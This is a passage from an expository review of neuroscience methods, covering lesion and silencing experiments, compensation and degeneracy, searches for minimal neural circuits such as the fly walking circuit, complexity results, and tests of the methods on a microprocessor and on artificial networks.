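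The two groups disagree mainly about whether LIP contributes anything to perceptual decisions, and less about what it contributes. Neither found a consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. A bias against one side shows that LIP influences the choice, but the monkey could be neglecting that side rather than missing the area that adds up the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that LIP in each hemisphere represents the evidence for both choices, so losing it in one hemisphere should mainly cause a bias. Silencing LIP in both hemispheres at their larger scale would test this better than silencing it in either one.

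### Loss followed by recovery

Researchers have started to look for the areas that compensate. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two studies that scanned monkeys while muscimol silenced LIP in one hemisphere. Activity rose in connected areas of both hemispheres, including the frontal eye field, which helps direct gaze. The increase may reflect compensation, but an area can also become more active because it has lost an inhibiting input.

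The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, are a clearer example. Each can trigger eye movements through its own connections to the brainstem. Bell and Bultitude report that monkeys that lose either one have trouble moving their eyes at first but recover, while monkeys that lose both have lasting trouble. Someone who destroyed only one and tested the monkey a few weeks later would conclude that it did not need that structure to move its eyes.

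The short-term result is different. In another study that Bell and Bultitude discuss, researchers temporarily silenced the colliculus and stimulated the frontal eye field. In about half the cases the stimulation produced no eye movement, and in the rest the eyes landed in unusually variable places. Bell and Bultitude take this to mean that the frontal eye field can replace the colliculus only after a period of reorganisation. But the songbird experiments suggest that the brainstem may instead have been temporarily unable to respond properly because it had lost its usual input from the colliculus. A deficit that appears at once and later disappears is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot by itself show which is right.

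### Separating instructive from permissive areas

These two explanations match the distinction between instructive areas, which supply information, and permissive areas, which keep other areas responsive. Quintana and colleagues propose telling them apart by silencing an area briefly, then for long periods, and then briefly again.

Destroying the primary visual cortex (V1) of seven mice that had learned to detect faint patterns made them much worse at the task the next day. Within about a week, they regained much but not all of their ability. The lesions also killed many neurons in the part of the thalamus that sends visual signals to V1, so it was unclear which loss explained the remaining deficit.

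Quintana and colleagues then used light to silence V1 in 13 other mice. In the first stage, the light came on in a third of the trials, and the mice did much worse on those trials. In the second stage, it stayed on throughout each session for six days. On the first full day, the mice already performed about as well as they had without the light. In the third stage, the light came on in only a third of the trials again, and the mice failed when it did.

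If V1 had merely kept another area responsive, and that area had adapted to functioning without V1, brief silencing should still have had no effect on the mice. It did have an effect, so Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive. Mice use it by default, although they can switch to another circuit when V1 is unavailable for a whole session.

V1 worked normally between sessions, so the other area might have gone back to depending on it overnight. If so, the mice should have performed badly at the start of each session in the second stage and then improved. But their success rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. This makes a slow readjustment unlikely. The first fifth lasted about 11 minutes, though, so this comparison could have missed a readjustment that took only two or three minutes because the mouse had adjusted once before.

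The light also reduced V1's activity by only about 76 per cent, so the mice may have learned to detect patterns from the weakened signal instead of using another area. V1 would then still be instructive, but the light experiment would not show that the mice could manage without it. The main evidence for that would be the mice with lesions, which had not recovered completely.

Partial silencing can do more harm than complete silencing. Animals can still retrieve memories when the whole dentate gyrus is silent, but according to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, silencing only the 6 to 9 per cent of its cells that were active during learning impairs retrieval. This may be because other areas stop relying on a silent region but keep using the distorted signal from a partly active one. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) similarly suggest in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*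 that other areas may treat leftover activity in the auditory cortex as normal input even when it carries no information about the sound.

Slonina and colleagues also warn against treating recovery as proof that an area was permissive. The animal may have healed from the operation, relearned the task, found another circuit or started to use a different cue. For example, lesions of the auditory cortex severely impair animals' ability to tell a rising tone from a falling one when both cover exactly the same frequencies. The impairment is mild when the frequencies only partly overlap, because the animal can then listen for the first or last note instead of the direction. The experimenter may also train the animal to compensate by rewarding correct answers while the area is silent. But if the experimenter withholds those rewards, an animal that can see the laser or feel the cooling may stop trying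 on those trials.

### What brain damage shows in people

Researchers can't choose where a person's brain is damaged. Stroke damage follows the blood vessels, so it rarely matches the boundaries of one area. Bell and Bultitude also point out that researchers usually see patients days, weeks or years later, after the brain has had time to reorganise. Temporary disruption doesn't always have the same effect as permanent damage. Permanent damage to the frontal eye field impairs people's ability to suppress unwanted eye movements, while disrupting the same area with magnetic stimulation has improved it.

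A patient who can name pictures but can't read has a dissociation between the two tasks. This is weak evidence that the tasks use different processes, because one may be harder than the other. Suppose both depend on the same resource, and reading needs 80 per cent of it while naming needs 50 per cent. Damage that leaves 60 per cent will abolish reading and spare naming. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one area impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another area impairs B but not A. A single shared resource can't explain both results, since the first would imply that A needs more of it and the second that B does.

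Many researchers went further and inferred that the two tasks depend on separate modules. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut showed that this doesn't follow, using an artificial neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damaging the connections that led from spelling to meaning mainly impaired its pronunciation of abstract words. Severe damage to another set of connections, which corrected errors in the meanings, mainly impaired its pronunciation of concrete words. Yet the network used both sets for both kinds of word, though to different degrees, partly because concrete words had richer meanings.

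Plaut also found that random lesions of the same size in the same place could affect the two kinds of word quite differently. A researcher who published only the most striking cases might therefore report a double dissociation that reflected little more than chance. Larger groups of patients reduce this risk, but they don't answer the main objection, that a network may have no separate parts for the two tasks.

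The objection applies to conclusions drawn from patterns of failure. But if a person performs a task while area X is not working, they do not need X for the task at that time, whether or not the rest of the brain consists of modules.

The best-known case is language and thought. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson discuss people with global aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language, usually after a large stroke in the left hemisphere. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems, and reason about causes and about what other people believe. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe damage of this kind. The men had great difficulty with grammar, but all three could do basic calculations, including problems that required working out the part in brackets first.

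Understanding a short sentence is normally much easier than working through a problem with brackets, so it would be hard to explain this by saying that arithmetic is easier than language. A few clear cases of preserved reasoning are enough to show that reasoning can continue without most of the language system. Other people with aphasia reason poorly, but this may be because a large stroke often damages neighbouring areas too.

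Reorganisation is a more serious worry. Perhaps these people reasoned with their language areas before the stroke and switched to other areas afterwards, as the mice seem to have done when V1 was unavailable. Fedorenko and her co-authors also rely on brain imaging, which addresses this. In healthy adults, the areas that respond strongly to language respond little or not at all during arithmetic and logical reasoning. Imaging alone can't show what a task needs, but a person is unlikely to be using an area that shows no more activity than it does during a control task. The lesion and imaging evidence have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion.

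The conclusion applies to adults who already had language when they learned to calculate and reason. People might still need language to acquire some of these abilities, just as the rats needed their motor cortex to learn a skill they could later perform without it.

### Combining brief, lasting and repeated interventions

Comparing brief, lasting and repeated silencing rules out more explanations than any one of them does alone. Repeated silencing requires a reversible method, since nobody can restore destroyed tissue and silence it again.

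| Brief silencing | Lasting silencing | Brief silencing again | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairs | Impairs, even with practice | Impairs | The task needs the area under these conditions |
| Impairs | Performance recovers | Impairs | The animal normally uses the area but can replace it |
| Impairs | Performance recovers | No effect | The area was permissive, or the animal has permanently switched to another circuit |
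| No effect | No effect | No effect | The area is incidental, or something replaces it at once |

When an animal has recovered and brief silencing no longer has an effect, the experimenter can test whether it relearned the task by withholding practice during the recovery. If the animal regains its old, individual way of performing without

practice, as Otchy's birds did, it has probably not switched to a new circuit. Recording from areas downstream can show whether their activity was disturbed and then returned to normal. *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* (Bray, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make similar recordings close to the damage. The researchers pass a current through two electrodes of an implanted array, which destroys a small patch of cortex, and then continue recording from the surviving neurons around it. They had made 14 such lesions in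 two awake monkeys.

When silencing an area never has an effect, the experimenter should check that the silencing covered most of the area, analyse the earliest trials separately, and test the animal under difficult or unexpected conditions. Jeurissen's monkeys would have seemed unaffected if the analysis had begun at trial 500, and the rats in the obstacle course would have seemed unaffected if nothing had collapsed.

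Even an impairment that persists through all three stages doesn't show that an area carries information the task uses, because the area might only keep other areas running. In the toy circuit, silencing the pump would stop the output every time, however long the experimenter waited. It helps to test whether the impairment is specific to some stimuli. Katz's monkeys judged motion badly only where the silenced MT neurons would have responded to it, which one wouldn't expect if MT merely kept the rest of the brain running. It also helps to record from a second area while silencing the first. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* silenced the superior colliculus while recording from LIP, and found that LIP's activity rose for longer and to a higher level before the monkey decided. This suggests that the colliculus helps to end a decision once LIP's activity is high enough, which is a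 more specific role than keeping LIP active.

Wolff's rats lost the lever-pressing skill without thalamic input to the striatum, and further training did not bring it back, so that input is a good candidate for a process the task needs. But silencing can't show whether the thalamus times the movements or only supplies a steady drive that the striatum needs to produce them. An experimenter could learn more by altering the thalamic signal partway through a sequence, within its normal range, and checking whether the second press came early or late.

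## Whether there is one minimal set of neurons, and whether it can be found

Most of the experiments described so far silenced one area at a time, which can't reveal neurons that can compensate for each other. Finding those requires silencing neurons in combination. There may also be several sets of neurons that are each enough for the behaviour, in which case no single set is necessary.

### Two neurons that back each other up

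Let D be the loss of performance after silencing, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete failure). If neurons i and j are interchangeable, D is 0 when either one is silenced alone and 1 when both are silenced. An investigator who silenced them one at a time would class both as incidental, but the pair is a vital set.

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, detect such pairs by measuring their interaction:

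γ = D(both) + D(neither) − D(i) − D(j)

For the backup pair, γ = 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1. A positive value means that silencing both neurons does more damage than the sum of the damage from silencing each alone. If i instead passes a signal to j and the behaviour depends on both, silencing either or both does 1 unit of damage, so γ = −1.

Another way to score neurons is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here, a neuron's Shapley value is the extra loss caused by silencing it, averaged over every order in which the neurons could be silenced one by one. In the backup pair, silencing whichever neuron comes second causes the whole loss, so each neuron scores 0 in one order and 1 in the other, an average of one half.

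| How the pair works | D(i) | D(j) | D(both) | Interaction γ | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups for each other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Links in a chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Independent halves | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The Shapley value corrects the mistake of giving the backups no credit, but it is one half in all three rows. It divides the total loss among the neurons, so a value of one half doesn't mean that i does half the work. Silencing i halves performance only in the last row. The share also depends on the other neurons. If the circuit had a third interchangeable neuron, i and j would each get one third, even though neither had changed.

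A third backup neuron would also hide the pair's interaction. Silencing any two of the three would not impair the task, so γ would be zero for every pair among them. An investigator would have to silence one neuron first and then test the other two as a pair. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs and about 4.5 million triples.

### Several minimal sets in one circuit

Neurons can also compensate for one another's loss without being interchangeable. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 10, and its four inputs, a, b, c and d, supply 6, 5, 4 and 3 respectively. (This adapts an example that Paclet and Duprat discuss.) Silencing any one input leaves at least 12, so an investigator who silenced them one at a time would call all four incidental.

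Three combinations of inputs are enough to make the neuron fire: a with b, a with c, and b with c and d. Each is *minimal*, meaning that it would no longer be enough if any input were removed. The two pairs are also *minimum* sets, meaning that no smaller set is enough. No input belongs to all three combinations, so no particular input is necessary, and a full description of what the neuron needs to fire has to list all three.

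An investigator could remove inputs one at a time until all the remaining ones are needed, but the result would depend on the order. Removing d and then c leaves a and b. Removing a first leaves b, c and d, which are then all needed, so the investigator ends up with a minimal set that isn't the smallest.

Paclet and Duprat distinguish *redundancy*, where the parts are interchangeable, from *degeneracy*, where different parts produce the same result. Redundant parts work or fail under the same conditions, but under some conditions one degenerate part can work while another fails. If a drug raised the neuron's threshold from 10 to 12, b, c and d together would still make it fire, but a and b would not. If the neuron instead had four identical inputs of 10, any one of them would be enough before the drug, and none would be enough alone afterwards. An investigator who tested only the original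 threshold could not tell whether the drug would affect the alternatives in the same way.

### Similar rhythms from different settings

The best-known example of degeneracy in neuroscience comes from the crustacean stomach circuit that Eve Marder studies. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated about twenty million versions of the part that generates one of its rhythms. According to Paclet and Duprat, versions whose connection strengths differed by up to a factor of 100 produced the same rhythm. A list of neurons would not distinguish these versions, because they all contained the same kinds of cell. The rhythm needed connections, but many could be far stronger or weaker without changing it.

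This doesn't mean the settings can vary freely. In *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms* (2024), Fyon, Franci and colleagues studied models of single neurons, one from the stomach circuit and one that releases dopamine. They generated many versions of each that fired in the same pattern but had very different numbers of ion channels, the pores that let electric current through the cell's membrane. About 40 per cent of the variation lay along a single direction, close to the one in which all the channel types increase or decrease by the same proportion. Such a change preserves the ratios between channel types, which largely determine the firing pattern. Much of the remaining variation came from changes that compensated for one another, such as increases in two channel types with opposite effects.

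So the incidental process here is a joint change in many quantities, like the idle direction in the z circuit. It is incidental only to the neuron's own firing pattern. In the models of Fyon and colleagues, a neuron with more of every channel responded less to external input, so the same change could matter to a task that depended on that response.

### A three-neuron circuit for walking

The most detailed search for a minimal set concerns walking in fruit flies. A fly can walk without its head, so its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, must be able to generate the walking rhythm. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated the part of a male fly's nerve cord that controls the front legs. Their model had 4,604 neurons, with connections taken from the connectome. Nobody had measured how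 excitable each neuron was or how quickly it responded, so the researchers drew these properties at random from plausible ranges and ran the simulation many times.

The researchers activated a neuron called DNg100, which carries commands from the brain and was already known to make flies walk. The simulated motor neurons began to fire rhythmically. They then silenced one *interneuron* (a neuron between DNg100 and the motor neurons) at a time, usually choosing a fairly inactive one. If the rhythm score stayed above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, they removed that neuron permanently. Otherwise they restored it. They stopped when they could not remove any of the remaining interneurons.

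Of 1,024 runs, 636 ended with the same three interneurons: E1 and E2, which excite other neurons, and I1, which inhibits them. DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1. After a short delay, I1 inhibits both E1 and E2. This removes I1's input, so the inhibition fades and the cycle starts again. The other runs ended with different sets, nearly all of which included E1 and E2. In a female fly's connectome, 70 per cent of runs ended with four interneurons: E1, E2, a third excitatory neuron and a different inhibitory one, I2.

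The researchers also silenced each of the three neurons in the full male network. Silencing E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took its place. I1 is therefore necessary in the three-neuron circuit but not in the full network. Pruning makes this kind of result likely, because removing every backup makes the remaining neurons necessary.

### What it means to certify the circuit

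In November 2026, Mahdavi and colleagues re-examined the circuit using the same simulator. They always kept DNg100 and the 144 motor neurons, since removing these would remove the task's input or output. Adding E1, E2 and I1 gives a set of 148 neurons. They tested this set with 32 random draws of the unmeasured properties, none of which they had used in their searches.

They measured loss as the fall in the rhythm score. A set counted as certified if they could be confident that its average loss was at most 0.05 and that it failed the original rhythm test in at most 20 per cent of draws. The 148-neuron circuit passed, with an average loss of 0.017 and no failures in 32 draws. But 32 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about 9 per cent, and the bound on the average loss relies on the draws being reasonably representative. A method that made no assumption about how losses are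 distributed would add about 0.22 to the observed average, far too much to certify a loss of 0.05.

Removing any one of the three interneurons, which left 147 neurons, or any two, which left 146, caused failure in every draw. Adding 73 random interneurons made almost no difference, while random sets of 76 that left out all three always failed. Swapping any of the three for the matching neuron on the other side of the body also stopped the rhythm.

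These tests don't rule out every smaller circuit. The 4,459 interneurons and other removable neurons form almost 10 million pairs and 15 billion triples, and the researchers tested only a few. Pugliese and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a circuit of at least three neurons. In simple models of this kind, a rhythm requires inhibition and either an excitatory neuron that excites itself or two that excite each other, and fly neurons rarely connect to themselves.

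### Changing the tolerance and the task

Mahdavi and colleagues found that I2 could partly replace I1. The table gives the results for four combinations of interneurons.

| Interneurons kept | Average loss | Draws that failed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| E1, E2, I1 and I2 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| E1, E2 and I1 | 0.017 | 0 |
| E1, E2 and I2 | 0.078 | 1 |
| E1 and E2 | 0.912 | 32 |

Starting from the four-neuron version, the interaction between I1 and I2 is 0.912 + 0.0004 − 0.078 − 0.017, or about 0.82, so they are almost a perfect backup pair. Their Shapley values are about 0.49 for I1 and 0.43 for I2. A researcher who looked only at the published circuit would call I1 essential and leave out I2, although the two neurons deserve nearly equal credit.

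With a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit was the smallest the researchers could certify. With a tolerance of 0.10, they counted at least three sufficient sets of 148 or 149 neurons. One was the published circuit, and another had I2 in place of I1. The third had four interneurons, but it is less certain because the paper elsewhere lists the search that produced it as having stopped at 4,046 neurons. The published circuit would fail if the 0.05 tolerance applied to every draw instead of the average, because it lost 0.33 in its worst draw. Adding I2 reduced the worst loss to 0.004.

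Mahdavi and colleagues report an interaction of −0.89 between E1 and E2, as expected for links in a chain, but only −0.06 to −0.10 for the pairs that include I1. The weak values make sense if the neurons were removed from the full network, where other neurons compensate for the loss of I1. If they were removed from the 148-neuron circuit, where losing I1 is as bad as losing E1, the same formula would give about −0.9 for every pair. The researchers corrected a sign error in an earlier version of this analysis and recommend that others reproduce the numbers before relying on them.

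They also searched for small sets that could perform a different task. The original task was to keep the average rhythm score of the active motor neurons at 0.5 or more. The new one was to keep at least half as many motor neurons oscillating as in the intact network. The best sets they found had ten interneurons for the original task and four for the new one. Only three interneurons, including E1 and E2, were in both sets.

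This evidence that the tasks need different neurons is weaker than it seems. E1, E2 and I1 can perform the original task within the same tolerance, so that task doesn't need ten interneurons. The search had missed the smaller set. The new task was also easier, since roughly one oscillating motor neuron was enough. Showing that the tasks need different neurons would require testing each set on the other task.

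The tolerance made a much larger difference in a model of the male fly's whole central nervous system, which has 176,422 neurons. The researchers always kept 18,752 sensory and motor neurons, which could not perform the task on their own. With a tolerance of 0.5, adding 93 others was enough. With a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest set they found had 113,578 neurons. It mattered which neurons they removed. Reducing the model to this set lowered performance by less than 0.01, while removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it by 0.73 on average.

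In one model of the nerve cord, however, the input and output neurons, which the researchers always kept, reproduced 95 per cent of the normal response by themselves. The researchers could then remove almost all the other neurons, but only because of where they had set the boundaries of the task. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting how well the input and output neurons perform alone.

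### From the simulator to the fly

All these sets were judged sufficient or insufficient in a simulator. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery of the walking circuit is partly circular, because Pugliese and colleagues had found it with the same simulator and the same test of success. An error in the simulator would affect both studies.

Experiments on living flies support some of the model's predictions. In the full model, activating DNg100 more strongly made the rhythm faster, and Pugliese and colleagues found that headless flies stepped faster when brighter light was used to activate DNg100. But the three-neuron circuit kept the same rhythm however strongly DNg100 was activated, so it can produce a rhythm but not control its speed. The model also correctly predicted that another command neuron, DNb08, would produce rhythmic leg movements. The researchers could not yet test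 the prediction that silencing E1 or E2 would stop the rhythm in a fly, because they had no genetic tool for targeting those neurons.

A second team instead traced connections from neurons known to start or stop walking. It identified a network of five neurons, only one of which was in the three-neuron circuit, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. Tracing only direct connections may have missed some neurons, while the simulation did not reproduce the coordination between left and right legs. The difference may therefore reflect the methods and the behaviour each team tried to explain, and doesn't necessarily mean that flies have two alternative walking circuits.

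Normal walking also depends on more than a rhythm. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* presents evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator, but that signals from the brain and from the leg's contact with the ground are critical for coordinating the movements within a step. The smallest set of neurons that can produce a rhythm may therefore be much smaller than the smallest set needed for normal walking.

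### Why the smallest set can be hard to find

Mahdavi and colleagues searched for the walking circuit in the simulator by silencing large groups of neurons at once. If the rhythm persisted, they discarded the whole group, and if it didn't, they split the group and tested the parts. This takes few tests when only a few neurons matter, because most of the others can be discarded in large batches. Five of seven searches narrowed the circuit to 148 neurons, each in fewer than 100 tests, and three of these found exactly the published set. The other two got stuck at 319 and 4,046 neurons.

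No known method efficiently finds the smallest sufficient set of neurons in every circuit. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) proved that six questions about a circuit are NP-hard, including what its smallest sufficient set is and how many minimal vital sets of a given size it has. They are NP-hard even for an investigator who has the connectome, can record from every neuron, and can silence or stimulate any combination of neurons.

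Finding the smallest sufficient set of neurons can be hard even in a simple circuit. Suppose the input excites many interneurons, each interneuron excites some of a row of checkpoint neurons, and the output fires only if every checkpoint is active. The smallest sufficient set then contains the fewest interneurons that can together activate every checkpoint. An employer has the same problem when hiring the fewest people who between them speak a given list of languages. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem, and it is NP-hard. The circuit has no feedback and its neurons are ordinary, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the interneurons overlap in the checkpoints they excite.

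Ramaswamy concludes that, in general, answering these questions requires a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP. But assuming they differ rules out only methods whose steps grow as a polynomial, such as n² or n³, and some rates of growth fall between polynomial and exponential. The proof also applies to the combined total of experiments and calculation, so someone with a perfect simulation of the circuit would need no experiments on the animal but might need an impossible amount of computing.

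When investigators can see only whether the behaviour survives, the number of experiments needed can be enough to make the smallest sufficient set impractical to find. Suppose any 11 of a circuit's 20 neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, and at most one set of ten is also enough. The only way to find out whether that set exists is to test sets of ten, and each failure rules out only one of the 184,756 possibilities. With 40 neurons and a possible special set of 20, there are about 138 billion possibilities. This circuit is contrived, but investigators couldn't tell from its behaviour before the search that it was one of the hard ones.

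Inhibition causes a further problem. Suppose a relay excites the output, a neuron K can block the output, and a neuron J keeps K quiet. Silencing J frees K to block the output, and the behaviour stops. Silencing K as well restores the behaviour. J is therefore not a vital set in the formal sense, because the input, relay and output are sufficient without it. An experimenter who silenced only J would conclude that the task needs it. One who pruned neurons one at a time would also keep J needlessly if they tested it before removing K and never retested it.

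### Circuits that are hard even to simulate

Sharma and Srivastava proved the stronger result that four of Ramaswamy's six questions are PSPACE-hard, including those about the smallest sufficient set and about which single neurons are vital. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all the problems in NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes much harder ones. Even finding a sufficient set that is fairly close in size to the smallest is PSPACE-hard.

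The proof applies to very simple neurons. Each is on or off, and it fires if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The weights are small whole numbers, and no neuron has more than six connections. Even when the investigator has a complete description of the circuit, it is PSPACE-hard to answer the seemingly easier question of whether the output will ever fire if the input fires once.

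In a circuit without loops, the answer is easy to calculate because the signal passes through each layer once and then stops. A circuit with loops can keep changing for much longer. If it has n on-off neurons, it can pass through as many as 2ⁿ states before repeating one.

Sharma and Srivastava use loops to build a counter. One neuron switches on or off at every step, another at every second step, another at every fourth, and so on, so together they count up in binary. A counter with 60 binary digits needs about 4,000 neurons in their design, slightly fewer than the fly walking model has. Counting through all its values takes 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 36 million years at one step per millisecond.

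The rest of the circuit uses the counter to solve logic problems. One example is whether x₃ has a value such that, for every value of x₂, some value of x₁ makes a given formula true. The counter goes through every combination of values, other neurons check the formula for each one, and another group tracks whether the results so far satisfy "there is" and "for every". The output fires only if the whole statement is true. A method that could always predict quickly whether the output will fire could therefore solve all such problems quickly, and these are among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

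### What the worst case leaves open

The simulation result puts no limit on how long the output can take to fire, but an animal has to act in time. If it must respond within one second and each step takes a millisecond, a computer needs to simulate only 1,000 steps. For a circuit of 4,000 on-off neurons, that is about four million updates, which any laptop can do almost instantly. The time limit makes simulation easy, but finding the smallest sufficient set remains NP-hard even for the checkpoint circuit, which responds in a few steps.

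Both proofs concern the worst case. They show that some circuits are hard to analyse, not that brains contain them. As with protein folding, the cases that occur in nature may be much easier than the hardest ones. Ramaswamy acknowledges this, but finds it worrying that the hard circuits in the proof look simple, and expects circuits that do more complicated things to be at least as hard. That doesn't follow, because a circuit can perform a complicated task and still have a few indispensable neurons that a search would find quickly, as the simulated walking circuit does. A simple behaviour with many overlapping backups, however, could be very hard to analyse. Experiments are needed to find out how often brains resemble either kind.

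Even an easy circuit can require too many experiments for one animal. Ramaswamy compared species from worms to elephants and found that most have more neurons than they live seconds. In those species, testing each neuron once, at one test per second, would take longer than the animal's life. The worm is an exception. It lives for two or three weeks, or somewhat more than a million seconds, which would be enough to test every pair of its neurons but not every triple.

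Ramaswamy describes an easier question about sufficient sets that would take only about 40 experiments to answer in a brain with a hundred billion neurons. So few can be enough because each experiment halves the range left to search. The experimenter puts the neurons in any order and silences the first half. If the behaviour survives, the experimenter next silences the first three quarters, and if it fails, only the first quarter. After about 37 tests, the experimenter finds a point in the list where silencing all the neurons up to it leaves the behaviour intact, but silencing one more abolishes it. The neurons after that point form a sufficient set, and at least one of them is indispensable to that set, though the set may also contain billions of neurons that do nothing for the task.

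## How the methods fare on systems whose workings are known

Neuroscientists don't know in advance which processes a brain needs for a task, so when a method gives a wrong answer, they may never find out. But they can test the method on a system whose workings they know, such as a computer chip or an artificial network, and check its answer. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made a similar point in a 2002 essay asking whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults.

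### Removing transistors one at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are switches, in enough detail to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow to play the games for long, so they studied only how the chip started each one.

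To lesion the chip, the researchers forced one transistor permanently on. They counted it as a loss of function if the chip then failed to draw the first frame of a game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | About 1,565 |

The chip contains no transistors specialised for Donkey Kong. Its transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps the chip to subtract, and of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong subtracts anything before its first frame. Damaging that transistor will stop only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need it too. Similarly, a neuroscientist who finds neurons that only one behaviour needs might be wrong to conclude that they are specialised for it.

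The experiment did show that damaging any of those transistors in this way prevents Donkey Kong from starting on this chip, but that result doesn't establish what the transistors do or that few other tasks need them. The 1,565 transistors that seemed incidental are incidental only to drawing a first frame, and some may matter later in a game. A transistor that is stuck on may also disrupt others that could have worked without it, as muscimol in the motor cortex disrupted the rats' lever pressing.

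Recordings from the chip were misleading too. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and found a few transistors whose spiking depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five they present is directly involved in setting the brightness. When they averaged activity over patches of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, with different frequencies in different places, but they knew these were by-products of the computation.

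They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal's future. It correctly detected that the chip's registers, which hold working data, affect its accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

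### Whether a chip is a fair test

A chip is in many ways a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers designed it, it does far fewer things at once, and a typical neuron has many more inputs than a transistor. Brains can also reorganise after damage. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences call for caution, but argue that many other differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It is small and free of noise, it has only one physical type of transistor, and they could record from or damage any part of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

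Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, so their study is a good answer to anyone who thinks that neuroscience mainly lacks data. It is less convincing as a prediction about lesions in brains. A general-purpose chip sends almost every program through the same few circuits, so what a transistor contributes depends heavily on the program. Some brain areas seem to be more specialised. For example, silencing the visual area MT spoiled monkeys' judgements of motion only in the part of the scene that the silenced neurons covered. Jonas and Kording also wanted the methods to reveal how the chip's parts work together, which is a higher standard than identifying the parts a task needs. Their study shows that standard methods can produce plausible but misleading results, though it can't show how often this happens with brains.

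"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would have been more informative if the experimenters could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as adding two numbers. Damaging the adder would then have made addition fail, rather than a whole game. It is hard to isolate one operation in an animal, because even a simple task requires attention, perception and movement.

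### Picking the right network from several candidates

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks that recognise images by how well their activity predicts recordings from a brain, and some have inferred from the rankings that the brain relies on a particular feature, such as feedback loops. But Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found that networks with very different designs predicted recordings from monkeys almost equally well in three of four visual areas. Either all the designs resemble the brain to a similar degree, or the comparison can't show which ones resemble it more.

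Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a target network whose design they knew. They recorded 3,000 units in each layer as it processed 3,200 images, and compared this activity with that of six candidate networks. One candidate always had the same design as the target, though usually with different random starting connections. The recordings had no noise, so this test was much easier than one on a real brain would be.

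The first test used linear regression to predict each unit in the target from a weighted sum of a candidate's units. For most layers, the candidate with the correct design scored highest, but for several layers in three of the targets, a candidate with a different design did. One of these targets, ResNet18, has no feedback loops, yet some of its layers best matched CORnet-S, which has them. An investigator who trusted the score would have concluded that ResNet18 used feedback.

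A second method compares the two networks' overall patterns of response to the images. It always ranked the correct design first, though sometimes by a small margin. Both methods did better with realistic images than with textures and noise. The second method also did better when Han and colleagues included all the target's units.

Another test is more relevant to neuroscientists, whose candidate models are unlikely to include an exact copy of the brain's design. Han and colleagues left the target's own design out of the candidates and asked whether the scores could at least identify its general type. They compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with 14 transformers, in which each part of an image can draw on any other part. The two types' scores overlapped for almost all layers, so a neuroscientist who tested only one or two networks of each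 type could easily pick the wrong type.

More accurate prediction may not solve this. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, already predicts the monkey recordings about as well as it predicts a second AlexNet. Han and colleagues suggest using images on which the designs should behave differently. For example, a researcher could check whether a change in one corner of an image affects the response to the opposite corner.

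### The influence of neurons nobody recorded

Recordings from a living brain usually cover a much smaller share of the circuit. In *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017) worked out how unrecorded neurons distort the measured connections. In their model, the measured effect of one neuron on another is approximately the true direct effect plus a contribution from every path between them through unrecorded neurons.

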